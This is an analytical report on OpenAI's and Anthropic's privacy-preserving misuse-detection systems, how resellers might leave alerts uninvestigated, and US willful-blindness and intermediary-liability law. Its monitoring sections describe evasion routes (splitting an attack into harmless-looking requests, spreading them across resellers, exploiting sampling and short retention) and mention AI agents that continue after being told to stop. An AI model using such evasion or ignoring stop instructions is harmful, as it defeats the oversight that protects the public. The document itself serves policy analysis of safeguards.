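Software can detect some misuse spread over many requests without showing the text to anyone at the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system for this, and both rely on the customer to investigate what the software finds. That suits a bank, which knows its employees and wants to catch any thief among them. It works badly if the customer is a reseller that prefers not to look, because the findings may then go uninvestigated.

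OpenAI's system is called Private Safety Processing (PSP), and Anthropic's is called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The companies announced them about two weeks apart in August and September 2026, after customers objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI already runs automated checks on each interaction from customers with zero data retention (ZDR), and Private Safety Processing (PSP) adds a comparison of related interactions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example in which several requests each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. OpenAI also hopes to use PSP to catch AI agents that continue after a user tells them to stop.

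OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. The customer sends a request, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check it as the model answers.
2. The text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
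3. OpenAI's software reads the stored text and looks for patterns across related interactions.
4. If the software finds a pattern, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and may send OpenAI some of the text to explain or appeal.

In another post that week, OpenAI added that its systems discard the text after analyzing it and keep only the signals about abuse.

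A customer that controls the keys can still let OpenAI's software read the text, which PSP requires. With an existing OpenAI product for managing encryption keys, the customer's key stays outside OpenAI, but OpenAI asks the customer to let its systems encrypt and decrypt with it. If PSP works the same way, holding the key lets a customer cut off access later but doesn't hide anything from the software until then.

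By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed two versions. Customers using "ZDR with PSP" must set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements. "Private Retention with PSP", formerly called "Eyes Off", applies when OpenAI tells a customer in writing that the customer can no longer use ZDR with a particular model. OpenAI then keeps text in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff don't read the logs unless the law requires it.

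Private Retention may detect less misuse than its name suggests. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests from its main API, which programmers use to call its models. If an attacker splits a task into 30 harmless-looking parts and OpenAI samples one request in ten, its software would have only about three of them to compare. OpenAI's documentation does not give the actual sampling rate and refers readers to an appendix of its technical white paper for details.

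OpenAI had planned to publish that white paper and begin the rollout in September. PSP is for eligible API and enterprise customers, so it does not change how OpenAI monitors users on ChatGPT's consumer plans. OpenAI's usual exception for suspected CSAM applies under every version.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system has three parts that customers can turn on separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption keys that they manage, and fully automated review. With all three on, the customer keeps the text in a service such as Amazon S3, sets the access rules, and has audit logs that record who opens the text. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of recent traffic for stolen credentials and for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberweapons or biological weapons. It sends any flags directly to the customer, whose own staff review them.

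Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents security chiefs at the largest US banks. Many of these customers already had employees trained and cleared to read privileged legal material or confidential financial information, and wanted those employees, rather than Anthropic's, to review flags. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer still helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under EFS, then, the customer's own staff may still read the traffic.

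Anthropic aimed to make EFS broadly available by late fall 2026. In late November, its *Covered Models* still described a phased rollout, with ZDR for some customers in the meantime. Companies have to apply, and *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that filling in the form does not guarantee access. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

The table compares PSP using the customer's own storage with EFS with all three parts turned on.

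| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Infrastructure the customer controls | The customer's own cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What reads it | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | The flag |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity | Not specified |
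| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| Who decides on enforcement | OpenAI | The customer responds to flags; Anthropic's role is not specified |

### What Anthropic learns about a flag

OpenAI says it receives a category and a severity. Anthropic says flags go to the customer, but has not specified whether it receives a copy, a count or nothing.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes the security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the banks involved. In his full statement, which Anthropic published, he says the bank keeps its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". A company that operates a detector could easily record when it goes off. Anthropic also says its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary ZDR, so it has not given up enforcing its rules against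 them.

Another customer that Anthropic quotes says its logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to" and that it controls what happens after a detection. But Anthropic could still receive a one-line signal while the customer keeps the logs to itself. Anthropic's staff probably don't see the text, but it is unclear whether they find out that something happened. For a reseller, this matters more than where the logs are.

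In August, before Anthropic announced EFS, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research described Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the supplier to hold the alert. If Anthropic receives nothing under EFS, it has gone further than OpenAI, and the customer holds both the case and the alert.

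### A bank receives a flag

Suppose someone asks a model how a brand of remote-access server handles expired logins. A few days later, the same person asks for a script that lists those servers on a network, and then for a way to copy large folders without slowing the network down. A network administrator might make any one of these requests, but 30 such requests over nine days look like preparation for stealing a company's files, and the software flags them.

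If the customer is a bank using PSP, its security team receives the full alert and identifies the employee's login in the bank's own logs. If she is a tester whom the bank pays to probe its defenses, the team closes the alert and can explain this to OpenAI. If she was on vacation that week, someone has probably stolen her password, and the bank cancels it. OpenAI knows only that the bank's account produced, for example, a severe alert about hacking. It has little reason to restrict the account if the bank replies promptly.

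Under EFS, the bank would investigate in almost the same way. Anthropic might never learn about the flag, but this would do little harm, because the bank has its own money to protect and regulators to satisfy. The bank can also judge the case better than either developer, since it knows which employees it has authorized to test its servers.

### A reseller receives the same flag

Now suppose the customer is a reseller with 8,000 users, whom it knows only by email address. It stores no chats and passes on no user codes.

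The reseller would have to change its practices to use either system, because the software needs stored text to compare. To use ZDR with PSP, it would have to set up its own storage. With EFS, it could store the text itself or leave it with Anthropic or a cloud provider. Either way, the reseller could no longer truthfully advertise that nobody keeps its users' chats. It could still avoid looking at the chats by renting a storage account and never opening it.

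Without user codes, the software would have to use similarities in the text to work out which requests came from the same person, and it might never compare 30 requests scattered among hundreds of thousands. The Stack reported that EFS customers can store data under their own retention policies. If that let the reseller delete everything after a day, the software could not detect a pattern that took nine days to develop. Anthropic could prevent this by setting a minimum retention period, but its announcement does not give one.

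If the software flags the pattern anyway, the reseller receives the full alert under PSP. Even if the reseller ignores it, OpenAI learns that the reseller's account has produced a severe alert and can demand an explanation or restrict the account. This gives the reseller some reason to investigate.

But OpenAI would have trouble telling a real alert from a false one. If the software wrongly flags one user in a thousand each month, the reseller's 8,000 users will produce about eight false alerts along with the real one, and all nine could have the same category and severity. A bank's staff might read the nine conversations in an afternoon, but the reseller won't read them and OpenAI can't. Unless the reseller starts passing on user codes, OpenAI has to either tolerate all nine users or restrict all 8,000.

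If the risk was severe, OpenAI could put an unresponsive reseller under Safety Retention and have its own staff read what the classifiers flag. The reseller's users would lose the main advantage of PSP, but OpenAI could find out which alerts were real.

Under EFS, the investigation could stop at the reseller. If Anthropic receives no signal, the person can continue until a single request is blatant enough to trigger a real-time classifier, though the flag still leaves a record that someone warned the reseller. If Anthropic receives a category and severity, it is in much the same position as OpenAI.

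Both developers could reduce this problem by requiring customers to answer serious alerts within a few days and to keep the ability to trace them to a user. Neither company's announcement includes such a requirement. It would add little work for a bank, but a reseller with a policy of not looking for misuse would have to change that policy or lose access to the model.

### Which intermediaries can use these systems

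OpenAI's announcement of PSP doesn't mention resellers, and its documentation does not set separate rules for a customer whose users are strangers.

Anthropic says it is working to support outside companies' products that serve customers eligible for EFS. It already allows certain products built on Claude to offer temporary ZDR to eligible business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. Otherwise, temporary ZDR covers only internal applications.

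Anthropic therefore seems to have in mind a chain in which it supplies a software company, which supplies a bank. The data company Snowflake, which supports EFS, says its customers' data will stay in their own environments, under keys they control. A bank that bought Claude through Snowflake could then presumably investigate its own flags. Cognition, which makes coding agents, says "customer data and identities never leave our side". Anthropic might then know that a flag concerned Cognition's traffic but not which customer was involved, and would depend on Cognition to find out.

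An anonymizing proxy for the public would probably not qualify under these rules, because it has no eligible business customers. It could still use Anthropic's most capable models under the standard 30-day retention rule, and reviewers at Anthropic or a cloud company could read what it sent. Anthropic's eligibility check may therefore do more than any part of EFS's design to prevent resellers from ignoring misuse. The check would fail if Anthropic approved a respectable software company without noticing that one of that company's customers was reselling access.

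### Patterns spread over several customers

OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks that PSP should detect, and Anthropic wants EFS to detect it too. But a single customer can have thousands of accounts, and neither company says whether its software can compare requests from different customers.

Suppose the person in the example sends ten requests through each of three resellers. The text of those requests is in three storage accounts, each with its own set of keys. To recognize the pattern, the developer's software would have to read all three accounts at once, or store enough information about the first reseller's traffic to recognize the rest of the pattern later. Gogia made the general point that a system cannot detect behavior over time unless it retains some information from earlier.

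Recording only a category and severity is not enough for this purpose. OpenAI might notice three hacking alerts in one week, but they could easily concern three different people, and ten requests might not trigger an alert at all. Software could instead keep a numerical fingerprint of each request and look for similar ones elsewhere. This would be closer to the monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, which groups similar text across accounts. However, a fingerprint detailed enough to match related requests may also reveal some of their content, and keeping it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to keep only narrow signals about abuse.

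Such a comparison could also expose one customer's information to another. If a bank received an alert because its employee's requests resembled those of someone at a rival bank, the alert could not safely include the rival's text. The developer would be the natural one to investigate, but it has arranged not to see the text either.

### What customers and developers have to trust

In both systems, the developer's employees may be unable to see customers' text, but software that the developer writes and updates still reads it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) is therefore too generous when it describes the systems as a move from a promise not to look at customers' data to a design in which the supplier cannot see it. Customers still have to trust that the software sends back only what the developer has described. A bank's audit logs could show which files the software opened, but not necessarily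 what it did with them afterward. Gogia thought PSP was entirely feasible and that the difficulty would be verifying it.

The developer also has to trust the customer, who might delete or edit the stored text before the software compares it. The developer could detect this by keeping a hash of each request it processed, since an edited request would no longer match its hash. But if the text was missing, the developer could not recover it from the hash.

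A bank can appeal a false alarm fairly easily, because it has the text and can decide how much to show. A reseller's user has no direct route to the developer under either system. If the reseller refuses to open its logs, an innocent user may be unable to prove their innocence unless they saved the conversation.

### Checks inside sealed hardware

A classifier can also run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), where it reads the request in sealed hardware and outputs only a score or a refusal.

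OpenAI began testing a related product, Private Inference, with a small group of customers on November 25, 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the product keeps prompts and answers encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, and that outsiders can verify the hardware's security. OpenAI offers Private Inference alongside PSP in a package called Private Intelligence. It has not announced a price for the product.

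This arrangement has an advantage over PSP and EFS for a reseller that prefers not to look, because the classifier can block a request inside the TEE without anyone at the reseller having to read an alert. The reseller also can't quietly remove the classifier, because users' software would detect that the program had changed. But the arrangement works best for requests that are harmful by themselves. To detect a pattern over nine days, the program would need an encrypted memory and some way to tell users apart.

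Users of a TEE have to trust the company that made the chip and whoever inspected the program. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such hardware can support strong safety checks without routine human access, but also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Updates are difficult because a developer revises its classifiers as attackers find ways around them, and someone has to inspect each new version before users have good reason to trust it. Publishing the classifier would make inspection easier, but attackers could then practice against their own copy.

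Someone the classifier wrongly blocks would have to supply a copy of the conversation to appeal, since nobody else can read it. The developer could then run the same version of the classifier on that copy and check whether the score matches.

### Topic counts and user codes

Software can also sort conversations into topics and report only the totals, much as DuckDuckGo does with a sample of Duck.ai messages. The totals might show that 2% of a reseller's traffic involves writing phishing emails, compared with 0.1% elsewhere. A developer could use such figures to decide which resellers to question. The figures would not identify the people writing the emails, and one person planning a serious crime would hardly change the totals.

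Users have to trust the software to discard the text and to leave out topics so rare that a count could identify someone. Individuals have little to appeal, because the totals don't link any individual to misuse. A reseller might need to appeal if, for instance, many of its customers were companies that train employees to recognize phishing, since their work could raise its phishing count.

Pseudonymous identifiers are more useful for stopping a particular person, if the intermediary assigns them honestly. An innocent user who is blocked has to appeal through the intermediary, which needs some way to match the person to the identifier. Cryptographers have designed anonymous credentials, which let a user prove that they are a member in good standing without revealing which member they are. These could help a service like Duck.ai, but it would still have to limit how many credentials one person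 could get.

### Whether automated reading is still surveillance

A critic can reasonably object that software reading private text is surveillance even if no person sees it, and that people may still avoid sensitive questions if a program could report them. A government could also pressure a developer to make software built to detect weapons research flag political dissent as well.

Another objection to PSP and EFS is that they require someone to store text that would not be stored under ordinary ZDR. When a court ordered OpenAI to keep its logs in the *New York Times* case, OpenAI had nothing to preserve for ZDR customers. If a bank or reseller keeps the text for PSP, a court could order that company to produce it, and a thief could steal it.

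The usual reply is that a computer already has to process the text to answer it, so another check does little harm if it looks for a few serious dangers and reveals almost nothing else. This is a good reply for a check that reads a request and immediately discards it, especially inside a TEE whose program outsiders can inspect. It is weaker for PSP and EFS, where copies are stored and customers cannot easily confirm what the software looks for. Topic counts intrude less on individuals because they reveal only totals. User codes intrude mainly by linking one person's requests.

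The reply also depends on what happens after a flag. A bank's employees usually know that their employer may monitor their work, and they can explain themselves to someone who knows their job. A reseller's users may have come for privacy, and they could lose access because of a flag's category and severity, although nobody has read what they wrote. Having a person read the flagged conversation might do those users less harm than a mistaken ban that nobody could check.

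## When does US law treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

Many US laws apply only to people who knew a particular fact, for example that a customer was committing fraud. A reseller that leaves a developer's alerts unopened may not know about the fraud. But under a doctrine called willful blindness, a court can treat the reseller as if it knew, provided the reseller believed that fraud was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. A company that simply chooses not to monitor its users will seldom meet both conditions.

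Willful blindness can substitute only for knowledge, so a prosecutor or plaintiff still has to prove everything else the law requires. Even knowledge may not be enough for liability, an issue the Supreme Court took up for copyright in Cox v. Sony.

### The deep-fryer case

The Supreme Court set out the modern test in 2011 in Global-Tech v. SEB (reproduced on FindLaw). SEB, a French company, had patented a home deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check its fryer for patent infringement, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling the copies to Sunbeam, one of SEB's American competitors.

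SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing Sunbeam to infringe the patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha had known about the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it that SEB had sued. A lower court thought it was enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too loose, but ruled against Pentalpha anyway, by eight votes to one, because a jury could find that it had met two stricter requirements:

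1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The first requirement concerns what the defendant actually believed, so it is not enough that a sensible company would have been suspicious. Pentalpha had researched the market and evidently thought SEB's technology was valuable enough to copy. On the second requirement, Pentalpha had copied a fryer made for sale abroad, and its chief executive, who held many US patents himself, knew that such products usually carry no US patent markings. The justices found his silence toward the lawyer even more telling, because they could think of no motive for it except to create "plausible deniability" in case Pentalpha was later sued.

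According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, *Global-Tech v. SEB* was the first case in which the Supreme Court let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge. Lower courts had already allowed this substitution for decades. *The Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Simons, 2022) lists cases about drugs, money laundering, identity theft, medical insurance fraud and child pornography.

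Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge, because a person can think a fact highly probable and still conclude that it is false. He said judges should not stretch a statute to cover willful blindness. But he added that trying to get rid of evidence may suggest that a person already knew. A company that deliberately avoids learning the facts could therefore lose even before a judge who disagrees with the doctrine.

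### Blindness, recklessness and negligence

The Supreme Court wanted willful blindness to be harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. The table shows the differences, using an invented reseller whose customer runs a romance scam.

| State of mind | What it requires | The reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed | Never thinks to check its complaints inbox |
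| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and going ahead | Has some suspicion of the customer but is too busy to look into it |
| Willful blindness | Believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation | Strongly suspects the customer and tells staff to delete the evidence unread |
| Knowledge under the Model Penal Code | Being aware of a high probability, unless one actually believes the fact is false | Strongly suspects the customer, whether or not it avoids the evidence |
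| Actual knowledge | Being practically certain of a fact that is true | Has read the scam messages |

The Model Penal Code is a set of model criminal laws that many states have drawn on. Courts often treat its definition of knowledge as a version of willful blindness. Simons calls this highly misleading because the definition does not require the person to have avoided finding out the truth. Sarch argues in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (2019) that the definition is both too narrow and too broad. It excludes a courier who thinks there is a 30–40% chance that a suitcase contains drugs and takes care not to look inside. But it includes a courier who thinks the chance is 60%, has no practical way to check and makes no effort to stay ignorant.

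Courts usually do not define "high probability" either. Simons thinks the drafters of the Model Penal Code meant more than 50%, since they required only a "substantial" risk for recklessness. If courts follow that reading, a reseller that believes there is a one-in-three chance that a customer is a scammer, and avoids finding out, would be reckless but not willfully blind.

Federal appeals courts also disagree about motive. Some, including the First and Eleventh Circuits, appear to require that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to escape criminal liability, but the Ninth Circuit does not. The difference could matter a great deal to an intermediary that stayed ignorant to please customers who value privacy.

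Courts also disagree about whether a person can be willfully blind without taking any action. Global-Tech requires deliberate actions, but the Seventh Circuit has accepted a purely mental effort to suppress one's curiosity as enough. The same court has tried to limit this idea by noting that the law does not expect every defendant "to act like Curious George."

Suppose OpenAI's Private Safety Processing sends a reseller a full alert about one user. If the reseller has set up a filter that deletes such alerts before anyone can read them, it has taken a deliberate action. If it merely leaves the alert unopened, a court that follows the wording of Global-Tech might treat that as a failure to act. The Seventh Circuit might still find deliberate ignorance if the reseller had a good idea of what the alert contained.

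### Three cases about online services

No court appears to have applied the doctrine to an AI intermediary that doesn't monitor its users. The closest cases concern companies whose users infringed copyrights or trademarks. Liability rules differ between copyright and trademark law, but the cases show how judges decide whether a service knew what its users were doing.

Aimster, an encrypted file-sharing service, lost *In re Aimster Copyright Litigation* in the Seventh Circuit. Its software let people search each other's computers for songs and copy them, but the company said it did not know which songs they copied. Posner (2003) answered that "willful blindness is knowledge" and compared Aimster's owner to a drug trafficker who pretended to be fixing his car so that he would not see the drugs change hands.

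There was plenty of evidence about what Aimster expected its users to do. Its tutorial used only copyrighted music as examples, including songs that the record companies had already complained about. For $4.95 a month, members of Club Aimster could download the 40 most popular songs with one click, which were always under copyright. Aimster produced no evidence that anyone had ever used the service lawfully.

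Posner called privacy a social benefit and said that a provider of encrypted messaging is not an infringer merely because some customers misuse it. But Aimster could not show that hiding the exchanges from itself added important value or saved much money. An AI intermediary could probably show this more easily, since hospitals and banks ask for such protection and some will not buy without it. The ruling was preliminary. The court upheld an order that shut the service down before trial, because the record companies were likely to win.

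In Tiffany v. eBay (2010), the Second Circuit considered a company that knew about misuse in general but not who was responsible. The jeweler Tiffany had surveyed supposed Tiffany items on eBay in 2004 and 2005 by buying some, and judged about three-quarters of them to be counterfeit. The trial judge considered the surveys flawed but accepted that a significant portion of the silver jewelry listed under Tiffany's name was fake, and that eBay knew some of it might be fake.

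The appeals court held that this general knowledge was not enough to make eBay liable. According to the opinion, reproduced by the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, liability required some current knowledge of which particular listings were counterfeit. eBay removed listings within 24 hours of a report from Tiffany and suspended repeat offenders. It also spent as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety and had more than 200 employees who worked only on infringement.

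But the court warned that eBay might have lost if it had suspected counterfeiting and "intentionally shielded itself" from discovering the listings or the sellers' identities. The mention of identities matters for AI intermediaries because a company that keeps the text of requests could still blind itself by refusing to find out who sent them. The Second Circuit also applied the willful blindness doctrine to copyright's safe harbor in Viacom v. YouTube, and in 2021 it reaffirmed the trademark rule in Omega v. 375 Canal, a case about a landlord. K&L Gates' *Manufacturers Must Not be Blind to Their Rights Against Counterfeiters* concludes that willful blindness is never a defense to contributory trademark infringement.

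Luvdarts v. AT&T Mobility, a Ninth Circuit case, is the most helpful to a company that does nothing. Luvdarts sold greeting cards that people could send by phone as multimedia messages. Each card carried a notice that the buyer could share it only once, but nothing stopped people from forwarding it more than once. Luvdarts sued four mobile carriers, arguing that they had been willfully blind to the copying on their networks.

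The court dismissed *Luvdarts v. AT&T Mobility* (O'Scannlain, 2013) without a trial. Luvdarts had to allege that the carriers believed infringement was likely occurring and took deliberate actions to avoid learning about it, but it had alleged at most that they ran their networks without caring about infringement. Luvdarts had sent the carriers notices, but these were 150-page lists that did not identify which titles people had copied, who had copied them or when.

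An ordinary AI router can read its customers' requests, while Luvdarts conceded that the carriers had no way to supervise copying on their networks. But the court's ruling on willful blindness did not depend on the carriers' inability to supervise. A router that could read requests but chooses not to would have a similar defense, at least until it receives a more specific complaint than the carriers did.

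### One reseller with three histories

The following applies the Global-Tech test to an invented reseller. It is analysis, not a holding.

The reseller has 8,000 customers and keeps no record of their prompts, although it could. One customer uses a model to write emails that impersonate banks. A prosecutor charges the reseller under a law that applies only if it knew this customer was committing fraud.

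| Why the reseller has no logs | Did it believe the fraud was highly probable? | Did it act to avoid learning of it? |
|---|---|---|
| It never kept any, for privacy reasons | Probably not | Probably not |
| It stopped after complaints about this customer | Probably, if the complaints were good | Yes, if the complaints were the reason |
| It advertises that nobody will see misuse | Unclear | Probably, if it gave up logging to keep that promise |

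In the first version, the reseller can be almost certain that at least one of its 8,000 customers is doing something illegal. But this is general knowledge, like eBay's, and the reseller has no reason to suspect this particular customer. It deliberately chose not to keep logs, but it did so to protect confidential text, not to avoid learning about the fraud. The prosecutor would need evidence that privacy was a pretext, such as an email in which the founder worried about what the logs might reveal.

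In the second version, two banks send the reseller copies of the fraudulent emails and explain that the fake website linked in them contained the customer's access key, which only the reseller could have issued. The next morning, the chief executive orders the engineers to turn off logging. The banks' evidence is much more specific than the lists in Luvdarts, so a jury could easily find that the chief executive believed that fraud was highly probable. Turning off logging would then be a deliberate action comparable to Pentalpha's silence toward its lawyer, even if the order covered all 8,000 customers.

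The reseller might still defend itself by producing a schedule from three months earlier that set the change for that day. It could also show that the chief executive sincerely believed a thief had stolen the customer's key, and that the reseller issued a new one and asked the customer for an explanation. But if the reseller only stopped logging, this version has the best chance of meeting both requirements.

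The third version depends on the advertisement's wording and audience. "We never read your chats" is an ordinary privacy promise, and a hospital might choose the reseller because of it. "Nobody will ever see what you use this for," posted on a forum where people trade stolen card numbers, suggests the reseller expects criminals as customers. If the reseller gave up logging to make that offer, it has probably taken a deliberate action.

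It is harder to prove that the reseller believed this particular customer was committing fraud. If nearly everyone who responded to the advertisement was a criminal, a jury might infer that the reseller believed each of them was one, much as Posner thought Aimster's owner must have suspected that perhaps all his users were infringers. The inference would be much weaker if most customers were programmers who found the service through a search engine. The advertisement could still be evidence that the reseller encouraged crime, which is a separate issue from whether it knew about a particular crime.

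### Is avoiding knowledge as bad as having it?

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that a willfully blind person is as culpable as one who knows. Scholars call this the equal culpability thesis, and many think it is true only in some cases.

*Contrived Ignorance* (Luban, 1999) gives the example of criminal defense lawyers, who rarely ask clients whether they committed the crime because they want to preserve deniability. They ask what evidence the police have instead, and cut off a client who seems too eager to confess. Kennedy cited this article in his dissent and thought it was not obvious whether a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying is as bad as one who knowingly arranges the lie.

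Some scholars, including Luban, have judged culpability by asking what the person would have done with the knowledge. If the reseller would have kept the fraudster as a customer after reading the emails, its ignorance made no difference to the victims and does little to excuse the reseller. If it would have closed the account at once, it seems less culpable. But nobody can observe what the reseller would have done, and defendants will claim that they would have acted well.

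Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, focus on motive instead. In their account, a person is willfully ignorant only if they wanted to stay ignorant in order to escape blame or liability. A reseller that chose not to monitor only to protect privacy would not be willfully ignorant.

Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) examines whether the decision to stay ignorant was justified. She defends lawyers who do not probe their clients' stories and doctors who do not check whether patients are telling the truth because, unlike a drug courier who avoids opening a suitcase, they have professional roles that give them good reasons to trust the people they serve.

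Hellman's approach suits AI intermediaries better than a test of motive because it lets a court consider each choice separately. Confidentiality is a good reason not to store every customer's prompts, but a poor reason to ignore complaints from two banks that have supplied a customer's access key. A reseller with sincere motives could therefore be justified in its general policy but not in how it handled one complaint.

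Sarch thinks willful ignorance can be as bad as knowledge because the person both takes an unjustified risk of harming others and violates a duty to make reasonable inquiries first. The second wrong can make up for the missing knowledge only if it is serious enough. Under this theory, it matters how easily the reseller could have checked. Reading a bank's letter takes five minutes and exposes nobody's chats, while reading the prompts of 8,000 people would be a large intrusion for a small chance of finding one fraudster.

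Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but doubts that courts can apply it accurately and fairly. He wants them to narrow it considerably or, preferably, suspend it until research shows that they can. His concern is relevant here because a jury that has just heard from a scam's victims may find it hard to distinguish a reseller that deliberately avoided learning about the scam from one that never thought about it.

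### Policies adopted before anyone is suspected

A company can decide not to keep logs years before the customer who misuses its service signs up. *Knowledge by Any Other Name*, a review of Sarch's book, describes his theory, which helps show whether such a decision could count as deliberate ignorance. Under this theory, the person must first foresee a risk in something they plan to do, know they could investigate it without undue harm, and wrongly decide not to. Later they must go ahead while still aware of the risk.

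A reseller that adopts a no-logging policy in January can foresee that some future customer will commit fraud. But it cannot investigate a customer who will not arrive until June, so it is hard to say that it failed to make a reasonable inquiry about that person. If the banks write to the reseller about that customer in July, it could log that one account for a week or ask the customer to explain. If it does neither and cites its policy, that refusal may count as deliberate avoidance, even though adopting the policy did not.

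The hardest case is a reseller that has made itself unable to read prompts, for instance by running everything inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). In July it can still question the customer or close the account, but it cannot read the prompts, so a prosecutor trying to prove deliberate avoidance might have to rely on the decision to install the hardware. One could argue that a company should not get a better defense by making itself less able to look. Posner took a similar view of Aimster's complaint that it lacked evidence of lawful use, calling its encryption a "self-inflicted wound." But if installing the hardware always counted as deliberate avoidance, every provider of private messaging would be at risk, which Posner expressly wanted to avoid. A policy adopted in advance should therefore probably count only if the company expected a particular kind of misuse to be common and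 chose the policy to avoid seeing it.

Some statutes define knowledge to include deliberate avoidance. *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (Sarch, 2017) goes further, proposing that people who repeatedly and recklessly let themselves stay ignorant could also count as knowing, even if they never consciously tried to avoid the truth. Sarch is particularly concerned about lawyers and accountants who have an incentive not to notice their clients' frauds. A reseller that received a credible complaint every month for two years and never followed up might fit this proposal better than it fits the Global-Tech standard.

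Sarch also proposes a rule for companies whose employees keep each other ignorant. Suppose a manager at the reseller tells the support staff never to forward complaints about fraud, so that the chief executive never hears about them and has no suspicions to investigate or ignore. Sarch would allow a court to treat the company itself as knowing what the complaints would have revealed.

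## Is knowledge of misuse enough to make an intermediary liable?

The Supreme Court decided in March 2026 that a company is not liable for its users' copyright infringement merely because it knows about it and continues to serve them. Knowledge still matters in trademark law, patent law and claims that a company aided and abetted a wrong. For some other claims, including negligence, a plaintiff does not have to prove knowledge and may argue that the company was at fault for not looking.

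An intermediary that avoids learning what its users do therefore gets much more protection against some claims than others.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about the company | Does ignorance help the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Contributory copyright infringement | It encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it | Little, because knowledge alone is not enough anyway |
| Contributory trademark infringement | It encouraged infringement, or kept supplying someone it knew or had reason to know was infringing | Yes, unless it had reason to know |
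| Induced patent infringement | It encouraged acts that it knew infringed a patent | Yes |
| Aiding and abetting | It consciously took part in a wrong to help it succeed | Yes |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | It could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement | No |
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm | Only if a careful company would also have been ignorant |
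| Product liability | It sold a defective product that caused harm | Usually not |

### From video recorders to file sharing

The Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so judges developed the rules. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), two film studios sued Sony over the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because viewers used it to copy television broadcasts. Sony could be sure that some buyers would infringe, but the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in its favor because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a program to watch later.

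The Sony decision was close. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) recounts that the justices first voted against Sony, and that Justice Sandra Day O'Connor then changed her mind. He suspects that testimony from the children's television host Fred Rogers, who was happy for families to record his show, may have decided the case.

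Twenty-one years later, the makers of two file-sharing programs, Grokster and StreamCast, argued that the Betamax ruling protected them because people could use their software lawfully. The Court disagreed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. It pointed to three kinds of evidence. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, an earlier service for swapping songs. Neither had tried to develop a filter. Both sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more.

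The lack of a filter is the closest parallel to an AI intermediary that does not monitor. In footnote 12, the Court cautioned that failing to take steps against infringement would not be enough for liability without other evidence of intent. Not monitoring could therefore strengthen a case only if other evidence showed that the company courted infringers.

Appeals courts had meanwhile been using a broader rule, dating from 1971, under which a company was liable if it knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. For online services, the Ninth Circuit asked whether the company knew that specific infringing material was available on its system and could have taken simple measures against it. This rule gave companies a reason to avoid learning what their users were doing, because that knowledge could make them liable for continuing to provide an ordinary service.

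### Cox v. Sony

The US Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026) ended the broader rule on March 25. Cox provides internet connections to about 6 million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor, which traced illegal file sharing to particular IP addresses and sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years.

Cox warned subscribers after their second notice, suspended some after further notices, and considered ending their service after the thirteenth. In that period, it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and preferred to protect revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

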